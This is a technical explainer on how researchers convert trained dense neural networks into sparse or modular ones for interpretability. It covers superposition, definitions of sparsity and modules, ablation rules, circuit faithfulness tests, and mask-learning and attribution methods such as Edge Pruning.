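# Turning trained dense neural networks into sparse or modular ones

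## Sparse and modular versions of a trained network

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units joined by weighted connections. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good, and usually leaves almost all of them nonzero. In such a dense network, nearly every unit affects nearly every unit in the next layer, which makes it hard to work out which parts do what. Some methods convert a trained dense network into one with few connections, or into one that divides into parts a person can study, remove or reuse separately. Engineers use some of these methods to get a network that is smaller or needs less computation. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, use them to learn how the original network works. These researchers must determine whether the structure they find was there before the conversion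 or came from it.

### The network as a graph

*A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) describes the usual way to represent a network as a graph, with units as nodes and connections as edges. Each unit multiplies its inputs by the weights on its incoming edges, adds the products and applies a nonlinear function to the sum to get its activation. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A weight of exactly zero is equivalent to a missing edge.

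Language models use an architecture called the transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Leaving out normalisation, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer as two additions:

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attn is the sum of several attention heads. For every position in the text, each head computes how much weight to give the other positions and copies a mix of their information in those proportions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to get a longer vector, applies a nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. The entries of the longer vector are the MLP's neurons.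 Heads and MLPs only add to the stream, so its value at any depth is the starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier components. A researcher can therefore study each contribution separately or ablate it, which means replacing it with zero, an average, or its value on another input.

A circuit is a subset of a network's units and connections said to carry out one behaviour. Its size depends on what counts as a node. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) uses very fine nodes, such as a single neuron or attention-head channel, and counts each nonzero weight between two nodes as an edge. Other researchers treat a whole attention head as one node, so raw circuit sizes from different studies are seldom comparable.

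### Superposition

Dense networks are hard to interpret because many of their neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several concepts with no evident relation. If each neuron represented only one concept, reading the network would be tedious but possible. The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron helps represent several. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated superposition in small artificial networks.

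*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two concepts share a single unit. Each concept is independently present (value 1) with probability p and absent (value 0) otherwise, and the unit holds their difference, h = f₁ − f₂. A later layer recovers the first as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). Both readings are right unless both concepts are present, in which case h is zero and both look absent. The expected total squared error is 2p², compared with p for a unit that stores the first concept perfectly and ignores the second. With p = 0.01, sharing makes the error fifty times smaller. The gain depends on the concepts being rare and on the readout being nonlinear. A linear readout leaves half of each concept's variance unexplained at any value of p.

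Representing more concepts than there are dimensions causes interference, so reading one concept also picks up traces of others. For d concept directions of unit length in m dimensions, where d is larger than m, the squared overlaps add up to at least d(d − m)/m over all ordered pairs of distinct directions, so some overlap is unavoidable.

Interference also affects the weights. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a note from the AI company Anthropic, describes a trained one-layer transformer as a list of direct effects of tokens, positions and learned features on one another and on the output, called virtual weights. The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to the output favours "utions" as the next token, though "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. The researchers attribute such useless or harmful weights to the crowding of thousands of tokens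 and features into 256 dimensions. They found helpful and harmful weights at every magnitude, so a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance.

In the same network, removing the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect on the output raised the cross-entropy loss, the average penalty for giving the right next token a low probability, by only 0.01 nats. But the rewriting had first expanded 2.9 million parameters to about 331 million, and the helpful virtual weights still outnumbered the original parameters, so the result does not show that the dense network contained a small sparse one.

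This fits a common way of thinking about superposition. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) presents a polysemantic network as a compressed version of a larger, sparser one in which each neuron represents a single concept. Converting a dense network into a sparse one would then be a kind of decompression. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) did the reverse, training a dense layer with 1,024 neurons to reproduce the outputs of a sparse MLP layer with 8,192 neurons. The normalised squared error was 0.078. A dense layer can evidently approximate a sparse one eight times as wide, but it does not follow that an ordinary dense network is a compressed version of one particular sparse network that could be recovered.

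A neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues give the example of two concepts stored on two units, one each. If that arrangement is rotated by 45 degrees, both units respond to both concepts, but the concepts don't interfere because their directions remain at right angles. Barez and colleagues therefore treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

### Weight sparsity, activation sparsity and small circuits

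Three different properties go by the name of sparsity. Picture a layer with four inputs and four units, and so sixteen weights.

- Weight sparsity: twelve of the sixteen weights are exactly zero, for every input.
- Activation sparsity: all sixteen weights are nonzero, but on any given input three of the four units output zero. Which three varies.
- A small circuit: all the weights are nonzero and all the units are active, but for one particular task a single unit does the work, and replacing the other three with their average activations leaves the answer intact.

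A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, so it has activation sparsity on a large scale. Gao and colleagues class it as weight-dense because almost all its weights are nonzero. They trained their own weight-sparse models from scratch, and in the sparsest, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. They found that circuits for simple Python tasks had about one-sixteenth as many edges in these models as in dense models with the same pretraining loss. One circuit, which selects a single or double quotation mark to close a string, has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

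Pruning a trained network does not necessarily have the same effect. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, pruned an image classifier until 70% or 90% of its weights were zero, retrained it to recover accuracy, and looked for the smallest set of nodes that reproduced its decisions about each class. These circuits took up an average of 15.0% of the nodes in the dense model, and 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more in the models pruned by the study's main method. The two results do not contradict each other, because Gao and colleagues counted edges in language models and Zhang counted nodes in image models, but together they show that weight sparsity does not guarantee small circuits.

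### Three meanings of "module"

A module is a group of units or weights meant to be understood, removed or reused as a whole. Researchers use at least three tests to decide whether a group is a module.

Some methods use only the network's graph and define a module as a group of units with strong connections to each other and weak connections to the rest. The normalized cut (n-cut) measures how well a division of the graph fits this definition, and is low when little weight crosses between groups.

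Other researchers define a module by what it does. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) treats a module as a cluster of units that function similarly. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) define a module as the weights needed for a chosen subtask. To find them, they freeze a trained network's weights and learn a mask, a list of on/off switches, that keeps only the weights the subtask needs. They prefer weights to units because two functions can share a unit while using different weights.

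Strong connections within a group of units are only weak evidence that the group has a separate function. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built a network from two halves of 100 units each, gave each half its own handwritten digit, and varied the number of connections between them. On two of their three measures, the halves began to specialise in their own digits only when fewer than about 1% of the possible cross-connections remained. By then the standard graph modularity score was above 0.49, out of a maximum of 0.5 for two equal groups. At 0.35, a score that still looks clearly modular, the halves specialised little or not at all. The network was tiny and its designers had imposed the split, so the exact threshold will not carry over to other networks.

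The third test is whether the piece can be reused wherever its function is needed. Csordás and colleagues trained a network to add two separate pairs of numbers, a task that needs only one adder. In the feedforward version, the weights selected for the first pair gave 100% accuracy on that pair and 1%, or chance level, on the other. With those weights removed, accuracy on the second pair was still 94%. The network had learned addition twice, in two specialised parts, and neither part could add the other's pair.

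### Routes from a dense network to a sparse or modular one

The methods differ in how far they depart from the original. Some only attach labels to its neurons, while others train a second network.

| Route | What changes | What stays fixed | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning to one behaviour | A mask only | The value of every weight | A circuit for that behaviour |
| Sparse fine-tuning | The weights | The overall architecture; the loss, within a tolerance | A network of the same shape that uses fewer connections |
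| Factoring weight matrices | Each matrix becomes a product of sparse matrices | Each layer's function, approximately | The same layers in a sparser form |
| Splitting weights into components | Each matrix becomes a sum of simple parts | The sum of the parts, approximately | Components, of which any one input needs only a few |
| Training a sparse student | A new network, plus bridges: learned maps between its activations and the original's at the same layer | The original, which serves as a reference | A separate weight-sparse network tied to the original |
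| Grouping neurons by weights | Labels only | All weights and outputs | Groups with little weight between them |
| Grouping neurons by activity | Labels; for experts, also a rule that runs only some groups on each input | Most or all of the neurons' weights | Groups of neurons with related activity, or experts |
| Cutting a classifier by class | A mask or deleted weights, sometimes with retraining | Accuracy on the chosen class, approximately | One small module per class |

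### Exposed, selected or created

Researchers commonly judge a conversion by its replacement fidelity, which is how closely the new network's outputs match the original's. They measure this by added cross-entropy loss or by KL divergence, which is a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. They also test whether circuits are sufficient and necessary. A circuit is sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything outside it is ablated, and necessary if the behaviour fails when only the circuit is ablated. Faithfulness is a stricter standard, which requires a circuit or converted network to work the way the original does as well as give the same outputs. Similarly, Shi and colleagues' scale of evidence ranks a substitute that preserves behaviour below an account that correctly predicts the results of new interventions.

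In the best case, the conversion exposes the computation that the original network performs. Gao and colleagues give a good example, though they started from a model that was already weight-sparse. They extracted a circuit that tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a bracket signal over the preceding text. If the model works that way, a very long list should dilute the signal and cause mistakes, and the full, unpruned model did make those mistakes.

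A conversion may instead select one of several computations that the original model could support. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication of the work by Gao and colleagues, reports a case involving sentences with two names, where the correct pronoun matches the first. Every example used for pruning paired a man's name with a woman's, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the gender opposite to that of the second name. Across 77 successful pruning runs with different random seeds, many of the circuits failed completely when both names had the same gender. The original model still gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on these sentences, so it cannot have relied on the rule those circuits used.

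The remaining possibility is that the conversion creates a computation the original network never performed. In the same replication, pruning was also tested on a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. It found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the real pronoun task. Pruning achieved this only by choosing which nodes to switch off, without changing any weights. Methods that retrain the weights have more freedom. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 to use far fewer attention links between tokens. On two test tasks, 40–50% of the most important heads were the same before and after. Only 5–10% of individual links matched, against 2–5% for heads paired at random. Draye and colleagues say they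 aim to reorganise the computation. Their result, like those of probably many conversions, lies somewhere between exposing the old mechanism and creating a new one.

Anyone who wants to predict, debug or edit the original network's behaviour needs to know which of these has happened. A selected or created circuit can agree with the original on every test example and still differ from it on a new input. A fault in a created circuit may not exist in the original, and deleting a selected circuit may not remove the behaviour if the original can produce it by another path.

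Someone who only wants a smaller model to use has much less reason to care where its structure came from. They can discard the original and judge the replacement by its size, speed and accuracy. Average accuracy is not quite enough, though, because pruning harms some classes far more than others, as Zhang notes.

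## Deciding what must be preserved and how to switch parts off

Before cutting anything, a researcher has to decide which behaviour must survive, what counts as a part, how to measure damage, and what to replace a part's output with when switching it off. There is no standard way to make these choices. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared seven earlier studies of language models and found that no two used the same procedure.

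### The behaviour

The narrow option is to preserve the model's behavior on a single task. The most studied one in language models is indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model reads a prompt such as "When Ann and Tom sat down to eat, Ann passed the salt to" and should continue with "Tom". Researchers usually define such a task with pairs of prompts. For example, *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) matches each clean prompt with a corrupted one that has the same form but a different right answer.

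The choice of prompt pair affects which components end up in the circuit, because a component that does the same thing on both prompts looks irrelevant. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in". Pairing it with "The Louvre is in" picks out the components that deal with the landmark, while pairing it with an Italian translation picks out those that track the language. Heimersheim and Nanda advise making small changes to the prompt when looking for a circuit and using a wide range of prompts when checking one.

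The broad option is to preserve behaviour on the whole training distribution, so that the converted network predicts ordinary text about as well as the original. This suits converting an entire network, but an average over ordinary text can hide damage to a rarely used skill. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on some skill, and the conversion raises the loss on those tokens by 5 nats. The average loss rises by only 0.0005 nats. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares circuits from two replacement networks only if the networks' average losses differ by at most 0.001, and even that strict limit would miss this failure.

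A researcher can also require a cut to preserve both accuracy on the chosen task and performance on other text. Senthil Kumar accepts a cut only if task accuracy falls by no more than 5 percentage points and perplexity on other text rises by no more than 5%. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, so the second limit allows the loss to rise by about 0.05 nats.

### The unit

A part can be as small as one weight or as large as a whole attention head or MLP. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) shows how much depends on the size chosen. Its five models have 234 to 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, but 229,376 to 350,208 MLP neurons. For each of six tasks, Li and Subramani extracted a circuit for every example by keeping the top-scoring 10% of nodes, then collected the nodes that appeared in at least half of these circuits.

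Under one of the two scoring methods, the shared set covered a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit when the nodes were heads and MLP blocks, and 3.9% when they were neurons. The circuits of heads and MLP blocks were stable partly because they were much the same for every task. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing the circuits of other tasks. The neuron circuits were far more specific to their tasks.

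There is also a choice between nodes and edges. Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it, whereas ablating an edge changes what one receiver gets and leaves the others alone. Senthil Kumar draws an edge from each head or MLP to every later one, which gives 2,041 edges in GPT-2. Each edge from a component w to a receiver r has a switch z, equal to 1 when open and 0 when closed. The receiver's input is

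x_r = Σ_w [z_wr · a_w + (1 − z_wr) · ã_w]

where a_w is the component's output on the clean prompt and ã_w its output on the corrupted one.

### The measure

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts these scores z into probabilities by p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j). Four measures are common:

- Accuracy: the share of prompts on which the right answer has the highest logit.
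- Logit difference: z_right − z_wrong, for a chosen wrong answer.
- Cross-entropy: −ln p_right, averaged over tokens.
- KL divergence: Σ_i P(i) ln[P(i)/Q(i)], where P is the original network's distribution and Q the altered one's.

Accuracy changes only when the top answer changes. If many components each contribute a little, removing one may leave accuracy unchanged, while a component whose removal happens to change the top answer looks decisive. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, because components add their outputs to the residual stream and so have roughly additive effects on the logits. Effects on probabilities are not additive, and the same increase of 2 in a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. In a test of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*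 (2023) found that the MLPs at the subject's last token looked more important when measured by probability than by logit difference.

The logit difference has limitations too. It doesn't capture anything that raises both answers' logits equally, such as a mechanism for recognising that a name should come next. It can also improve because the wrong answer's logit has fallen, even if the right answer's logit hasn't risen.

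Cross-entropy compares a network's predictions with the text, so two networks can have the same loss and make different mistakes. This matters more when a conversion retrains the weights. Senthil Kumar trains to reduce the KL divergence from the original model, because training on the right answers could let the network relearn the task through whatever connections remain. KL divergence counts every departure from the original model's predictions, in either direction, but many of these have nothing to do with the task.

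Averaging can hide failures under any of these measures. Miller and colleagues calculated the percentage of GPT-2's logit difference that a published IOI circuit recovered. The average looked good, but many individual prompts were far off, and a few had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Averaging the per-prompt percentages also gave substantially higher scores than averaging the logit differences first and then taking the percentage.

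### Ablation rules

Zero ablation replaces a part's output with zero. Doing so assumes that zero means "absent", which may be wrong for a unit that usually outputs, say, 5. Later layers may depend on that constant, so removing it can disrupt the network for reasons unrelated to the task.

Mean ablation replaces a part's output with its average over a set of inputs. This keeps what is constant across that set and removes what varies, so the choice of set matters. In Miller and colleagues' tests, the IOI circuit's score rose steadily with the number of prompts used for the average.

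Interchange ablation, also called resample ablation or activation patching, replaces a part's output with its output on another input, often the corrupted half of a pair. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports the main argument for it, that replacing activations with zeros or means takes a network too far from activations it could really have. With interchange, each replacement value is realistic, but the network then runs on a mixture of activations from two inputs, and that mixture may never occur naturally.

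These rules can lead to different conclusions about what belongs to the task. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer, compiled from a program, that outputs the proportion of characters so far that are x's. One of its edges carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Interchange ablation leaves this information in place, so the edge looks unnecessary. Zero ablation removes it, and the model fails at the task. Both results are correct, because zero ablation tests the whole computation, while interchange ablation tests only the part that varies between inputs.

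Scores can also vary widely with the ablation method. In the original study, the IOI circuit recovered 87% of the logit difference under mean ablation of nodes. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, which fits the circuit's definition better, the median score was well over 100%. Interchange ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation.

All three rules usually switch off everything outside the circuit at once, which tests only one altered network. Random-subset ablation tests many, by leaving some of the outside parts on, or partly on, at random. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, do this with components of the weights. They give each component an importance g between 0 and 1 on the current input and multiply it by

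m = g + (1 − g) · r

with r drawn at random between 0 and 1. A component with g = 1 always stays on, and one with g = 0 can take any strength. The assumption is that if a part is irrelevant, any amount of it should be harmless.

Random draws seldom hit the worst combination of values for r, so adversarial ablation searches for it by adjusting r to make the KL divergence as large as possible. Bushnaq and colleagues use this method in both training and testing. The ablation rule has to include the number of search steps, because the result can depend on it. For their decomposition of a small language model, the divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps and 40.2 after 320.

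An unrestricted search is probably too strict a test. In a network with superposition, each unused circuit adds a little noise to the output, and most of the noise cancels. A search could remove all the negative noise and keep all the positive, which would break a circuit that most people would accept. When Bushnaq and colleagues test a decomposition, they therefore restrict the search to one set of values for a whole batch of inputs, so that it finds only faults that recur across inputs.

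*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) replaces the search with a proof. It uses neural network verification software to certify, on vision models, that a circuit's output stays within a set distance of the original network's for every combination of activations outside the circuit that inputs in a given region can produce.

Layer normalisation can make a small circuit look more capable than it is under several of these rules. It rescales the residual stream to a standard size before passing it to the next component. If a unit contributes 1 to a vector of length 10, its contribution is 0.1 after the vector is rescaled to length 1. If ablation removes most of the other contributions and the vector shrinks to length 2, the same unit contributes 0.5 after rescaling. A few units can then produce a confident answer that they could not have produced in the intact network.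 To prevent this, a researcher can record the intact network's scaling factors on each input and reuse them in the ablated run.

### Testing sufficiency and necessity

Let C be the circuit and m the average score on the task, usually a logit difference. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) puts the results of both tests on a scale where 0 is the score with everything ablated and 1 is the intact model's:

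kept = [m(only C on) − m(all off)] / [m(all on) − m(all off)]

left over = [m(only C off) − m(all off)] / [m(all on) − m(all off)]

The first number measures sufficiency and is 1 for a perfect circuit. The second measures necessity and is 0 for a perfect circuit. Many papers call the first number "faithfulness", though it compares only outputs.

The first number can exceed 1. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), a set of 189 attention heads performed better alone than the intact model, under both mean and interchange ablation. This happens when the parts outside the circuit suppress the answer on balance, and it means the circuit has left out some of the original computation. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (*Slaying the Hydra*, 2026) point out that one common summary score nevertheless rewards a circuit for overshooting the original, while another penalises it.

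A circuit can be enough to produce an answer without being necessary, because the network may have another way to get it. *Sparse Transformer* reports a 20-neuron circuit for each of 16 prompts. Fourteen of these circuits were enough to keep at least 95% of the right token's probability, but removing the circuit cut that probability to a fifth or less in only eleven cases.

A related problem is that backup components can make the normal ones look dispensable. In GPT-2, some heads take over the indirect object identification (IOI) task when a researcher ablates the heads that normally do it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the normal heads reduced the logit difference by 0.14, while ablating the backups reduced it by 0.74. When they also held varying sets of later components at their original values to prevent them from compensating, the reductions were 1.16 for the normal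 heads and 0.60 for the backups.

Another version of the sufficiency test runs the network on the corrupted prompt and inserts the circuit's activations from the clean prompt. This version is easier to pass because the activation of a single late unit already reflects the computation of every earlier layer. Inserting that activation may restore the answer even if the circuit leaves out the earlier units.

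The necessity test also needs a baseline, since removing any large set of parts does some damage. Li and Subramani remove a random set with the same number of heads and MLP blocks, and count only how much more accuracy the model loses when the circuit is removed instead. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges of the same size, and every circuit beat all 100.

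### A worked example with three units

Suppose a network's output is the sum of three units, u, p and q, and the sign of the output is the answer. On input A their values are u = +2, p = +4 and q = −4, and on input B they have the opposite signs. The intact network outputs +2 on A and −2 on B. Each unit averages zero over the two inputs, so zero ablation and mean ablation are the same here. The table gives the output on A for every subset of the units; on B the signs are reversed. The KL column treats the output as a logit difference between two answers.

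| Units kept | Output, others at zero | Answer | KL from intact | Output, others at their B values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | tie | 0.33 | −2 |
| u | +2 | right | 0 | +2 |
| p | +4 | right | 0.13 | +6 |
| q | −4 | wrong | 3.18 | −10 |
| u, p | +6 | right | 0.35 | +10 |
| u, q | −2 | wrong | 1.52 | −6 |
| p, q | 0 | tie | 0.33 | −2 |
| u, p, q | +2 | right | 0 | +2 |

Unit p passes both tests because it gives the right sign alone, and removing it leaves u and q, which give the wrong sign. Interchange ablation gives the same result. Unit u also passes if a tie counts as failure, but p looks better because removing it lowers the output by 4, while removing u lowers it by only 2.

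Yet in the intact network q always cancels p, so u alone determines the sign. On a new input with u = +2, p = −4 and q = +4, the network would still output "plus", but a circuit containing only p would output "minus".

Requiring the smallest circuit does not help choose between u and p, since they are equally small. Hadad and colleagues describe a common search that removes parts one at a time as long as the behaviour is preserved. In this example, the search must start by removing q. It then removes whichever of u and p it tries first and returns the other.

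Random-subset ablation also fails to distinguish keeping u from keeping p. If u stays on while p and q are switched on or off at random, the outputs are +2, +6, −2 and +2, so the sign is right in three cases out of four. If p stays on while u and q vary, the outputs are +4, +6, 0 and +2, and the sign is again right in three cases out of four. An adversarial search rejects both choices because it finds the case where each one fails.

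Together, u and p form the smallest set of parts that keeps the sign of the output the same however the other parts are set. They add 6, and q can subtract at most 4. The circuit includes p only to guard against the case where a researcher switches p off but leaves q on.

It also fails when measured by KL divergence. With q off, its divergence is 0.35, slightly worse than that of a network with all three units off. Under that measure, only the full set of three is safe. Bushnaq and colleagues accept this consequence. They count two parts as important if the parts cancel and a researcher can remove them together but not separately.

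If p and q are merged into one part, that part outputs zero on both inputs. Switching it off therefore changes nothing, and u alone passes every test with a divergence of zero. Merging makes the adversarial test easier to pass, as Bushnaq and colleagues note of their own components, because the search can no longer switch p and q separately.

The circuit found in this network was therefore p, u, both u and p, or all three units, depending on the choice of units, measure and ablation rule. Researchers should state these choices when they report a circuit, and check that the choices match before comparing two circuits.

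## Pruning a frozen network down to one behaviour

Researchers can test every subset of three units, but they can't test all 2^2041 possible circuits formed from the 2,041 edges in GPT-2's graph. So they either estimate each part's importance and keep the highest-scoring parts, or use gradient descent to learn a mask over all the parts together. Both approaches leave the trained weights unchanged.

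### Learning a mask

Gradient descent adjusts a number by following the slope of the loss, but an on/off switch has no useful slope. Suppose a node is on whenever its score τ is above zero. Lowering τ from 0.3 to 0.2 leaves the output unchanged, so the slope is zero. With a surrogate gradient, the network still runs with the hard switch, but the training program calculates the slope as if the switch were the sigmoid σ(τ) = 1/(1 + e^−τ), a smooth S-shaped curve.

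Gao and colleagues prune both sparse and dense transformers this way:

1. Give every node i a score τ_i. The nodes are MLP neurons, attention channels, and the individual entries that each block reads from or writes to the residual stream. One mask covers all prompts and all positions in the text.
2. Start the scores at small random values around 0.1, so that the nodes begin switched on.
3. Run the network with m_i = 1 if τ_i is above zero and m_i = 0 otherwise. Each node outputs m_i·x_i + (1 − m_i)·x̄_i, where x_i is its normal activation and x̄_i its average over the pretraining text.
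4. Compute the loss, which is the cross-entropy on the task plus λ times the number of nodes still on.
5. Update the scores using the surrogate slope, then clamp them to the range from −1 to 1.
6. After training, search for the number of nodes that just meets a target loss, normally 0.15.

Suppose λ = 0.0001 and a node has a score of 0.1, where the sigmoid's slope is about 0.25. If switching the node on lowers the task loss at a rate of 0.02, the combined slope of loss and penalty is 0.25 × (−0.02 + 0.0001), or about −0.005, so gradient descent raises the score and the node stays on. If the rate is only 0.00002, the penalty outweighs the benefit, and the score falls until the node switches off. The surrogate slope is still positive for scores below zero, so a switched-off node can turn back on if later removals make it useful.

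The method needs a lot of tuning. For each pair of model and task, Gao and colleagues run 256 pruning jobs to tune eight settings, and the first runs generally give poor results. The pruned model's probabilities are often badly calibrated, so they also rescale and shift its logits before scoring it. They say they are unsure whether this adjustment is justified in general.

Mean ablation was chosen after interchange ablation gave good scores too easily. In one task, the model must remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so interchange ablation leaves the name in place, and the resulting circuit omits the step that copies it.

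An older method uses random switches. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, learn a number θ for each switch. On every training step they draw U uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute

s = σ((ln[U/(1 − U)] + θ)/β)

z = min(1, max(0, 1.2s − 0.1))

The second line stretches s to run from −0.1 to 1.1 and clips the result to between 0 and 1, so the switch z is often exactly 0 or 1 but has a usable slope in between. With θ = 0 and β = 2/3, z is exactly 0 in 17% of draws and exactly 1 in another 17%. The size penalty is the average, over all switches, of the probability that a switch is not zero, which is given by the smooth formula σ(θ − β·ln(0.1/1.1)). *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) uses the same switches and rounds them to 0 or 1 after training.

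A fractional switch shrinks a weight instead of keeping or deleting it, which could change what the network computes. Csordás and colleagues avoid this by rounding every random draw to 0 or 1 during training and using a surrogate gradient. Gao and colleagues also tried random switches for pruning, but could not get results as good as those from their own method.

### Ranking parts by attribution

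It is much cheaper to score every edge once and keep the top of the list. Recall that a switch z on the edge from component w to receiver r mixes the component's clean output a_w with its corrupted output ã_w. The slope of the task measure M with respect to that switch is

score = (a_w − ã_w) · ∂M/∂x_r

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of ablating an edge by assuming that the effect grows linearly as the edge is gradually ablated. A single backward pass gives ∂M/∂x_r for every receiver, and so a score for every edge.

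The assumption fails where the measure has levelled off. Suppose two edges each contribute 0.9 to a measure that cannot exceed 1. With both on, their contributions add up to 1.8, so a small change to either edge doesn't change the measure. Both edges therefore score zero, even though removing both destroys the behaviour.

The integrated-gradient version, EAP-IG, averages the slope over a series of steps between the corrupted and clean states. If both switches in the example open gradually together, each has a slope of 0.9 until the total reaches 1, a little over halfway through, and zero afterwards. Each edge therefore scores 0.5, and the two scores correctly add up to 1. But EAP-IG scores both edges equally even though either one alone would supply 0.9. A learned mask can drop one of them, because once it is off, the loss depends on the other.

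Senthil Kumar compared several rankings on four behaviours in eight language models, allowing each circuit to lose at most 5 percentage points of accuracy. The published ratios imply that circuits from plain EAP were on average about 2.3 times as large as those from EAP-IG, and circuits from a random ordering about 13 times as large. Recomputing the EAP-IG scores after every cut made the circuits only about 9% smaller. Gao and colleagues found a larger gain from learning the mask, which produced much smaller circuits than attribution did at every target loss they tried.

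### Edge Pruning

In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) learn a mask over edges. They use random switches and interchange ablation, and minimise the KL divergence from the full model's output.

Pruning edges requires a different implementation from pruning nodes. In an ordinary transformer, every component at a given depth reads the same residual stream. Once edges can be pruned separately, each component may need a different input, so the program has to store every earlier output and sum the ones each component still receives, which takes more memory.

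Instead of a fixed penalty on size, Bhaskar and colleagues set a target sparsity t and add

λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)²

to the loss, where s is the current sparsity. They raise t steadily from zero, and adjust λ₁ and λ₂ during training to increase the pressure while the mask falls short of the target. With edge switches alone, the search had trouble reaching high sparsity. They therefore added a switch for each node, which can close all its outgoing edges at once.

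Three methods were tested on indirect object identification in GPT-2, each producing a circuit that kept about 3.4% of the model's edges. One of them, ACDC, tries removing each edge in turn and leaves out those whose removal does little damage.

| Method | KL divergence, 200 examples | Time | KL divergence, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | not run | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
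| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

For comparison, choosing at random between the two names gives a divergence of 0.69. Edge Pruning's advantage was smaller on simpler tasks, such as choosing between "he" and "she". The method also exactly recovered the known circuits in two small transformers compiled from programs, the only cases where Bhaskar and colleagues had a correct answer to compare with.

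Bhaskar and colleagues then applied the method to CodeLlama-13B, a model with 3.9 million edges, on the task of evaluating true-or-false expressions. One circuit of 1,041 edges had an accuracy of 79.25%, against 82% for the full model, but the two gave different answers on 10% of the prompts. The run took about 35 hours on 32 GPUs, and they could interpret only a small region of the result. Gao and colleagues' much smaller circuits came from models that were weight-sparse from the start.

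### Do trained networks contain separable parts?

Other researchers had already used masks to adapt a trained image classifier to new tasks. Cao and colleagues used them to find out what BERT, a pretrained language model, had learned in training. Researchers usually test such a model for knowledge of grammar by training a small classifier, called a probe, on its activations, but the probe may learn the task by itself. Cao and colleagues instead trained a mask and an output layer. On dependency parsing (working out which words in a sentence depend on which), the masked model scored 86.9%, compared with 76.7% for a probe with one hidden layer and 89.9% for BERT with all its weights retrained. When they reset BERT's layers to random weights, the mask and the probe both scored about 54%.

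The remaining weights were in different layers for different tasks, with those for labelling parts of speech lowest, those for parsing higher, and those for recognising names highest. This suggests that the tasks are partly separate, but it does not prove that the network could still do one task if the weights for another were removed.

Csordás and colleagues trained a feedforward network to add or multiply two numbers, depending on an instruction, and then learned a mask for each operation. With the addition mask, the network scored 100% on addition and 0% on multiplication, and it tended to add even when instructed to multiply. But the operations were only partly separate. Deleting the addition weights cut accuracy on addition to 13% but left multiplication at 69%, while deleting the multiplication weights reduced both to 20% or less. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition.

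Their networks were much worse at reusing one part for the same job in two places, as with the network that learned addition twice. To check that their mask method could detect sharing, Csordás and colleagues edited a network to force both additions through the same hidden weights. The masks for the two additions then overlapped almost completely in the hidden layers. They also trained a network on a series of digit-recognition tasks that differed only in how the pixels were scrambled. A new first layer would have been enough for each task, but the tasks shared less than 20% of their later weights until the network began to run out of capacity.

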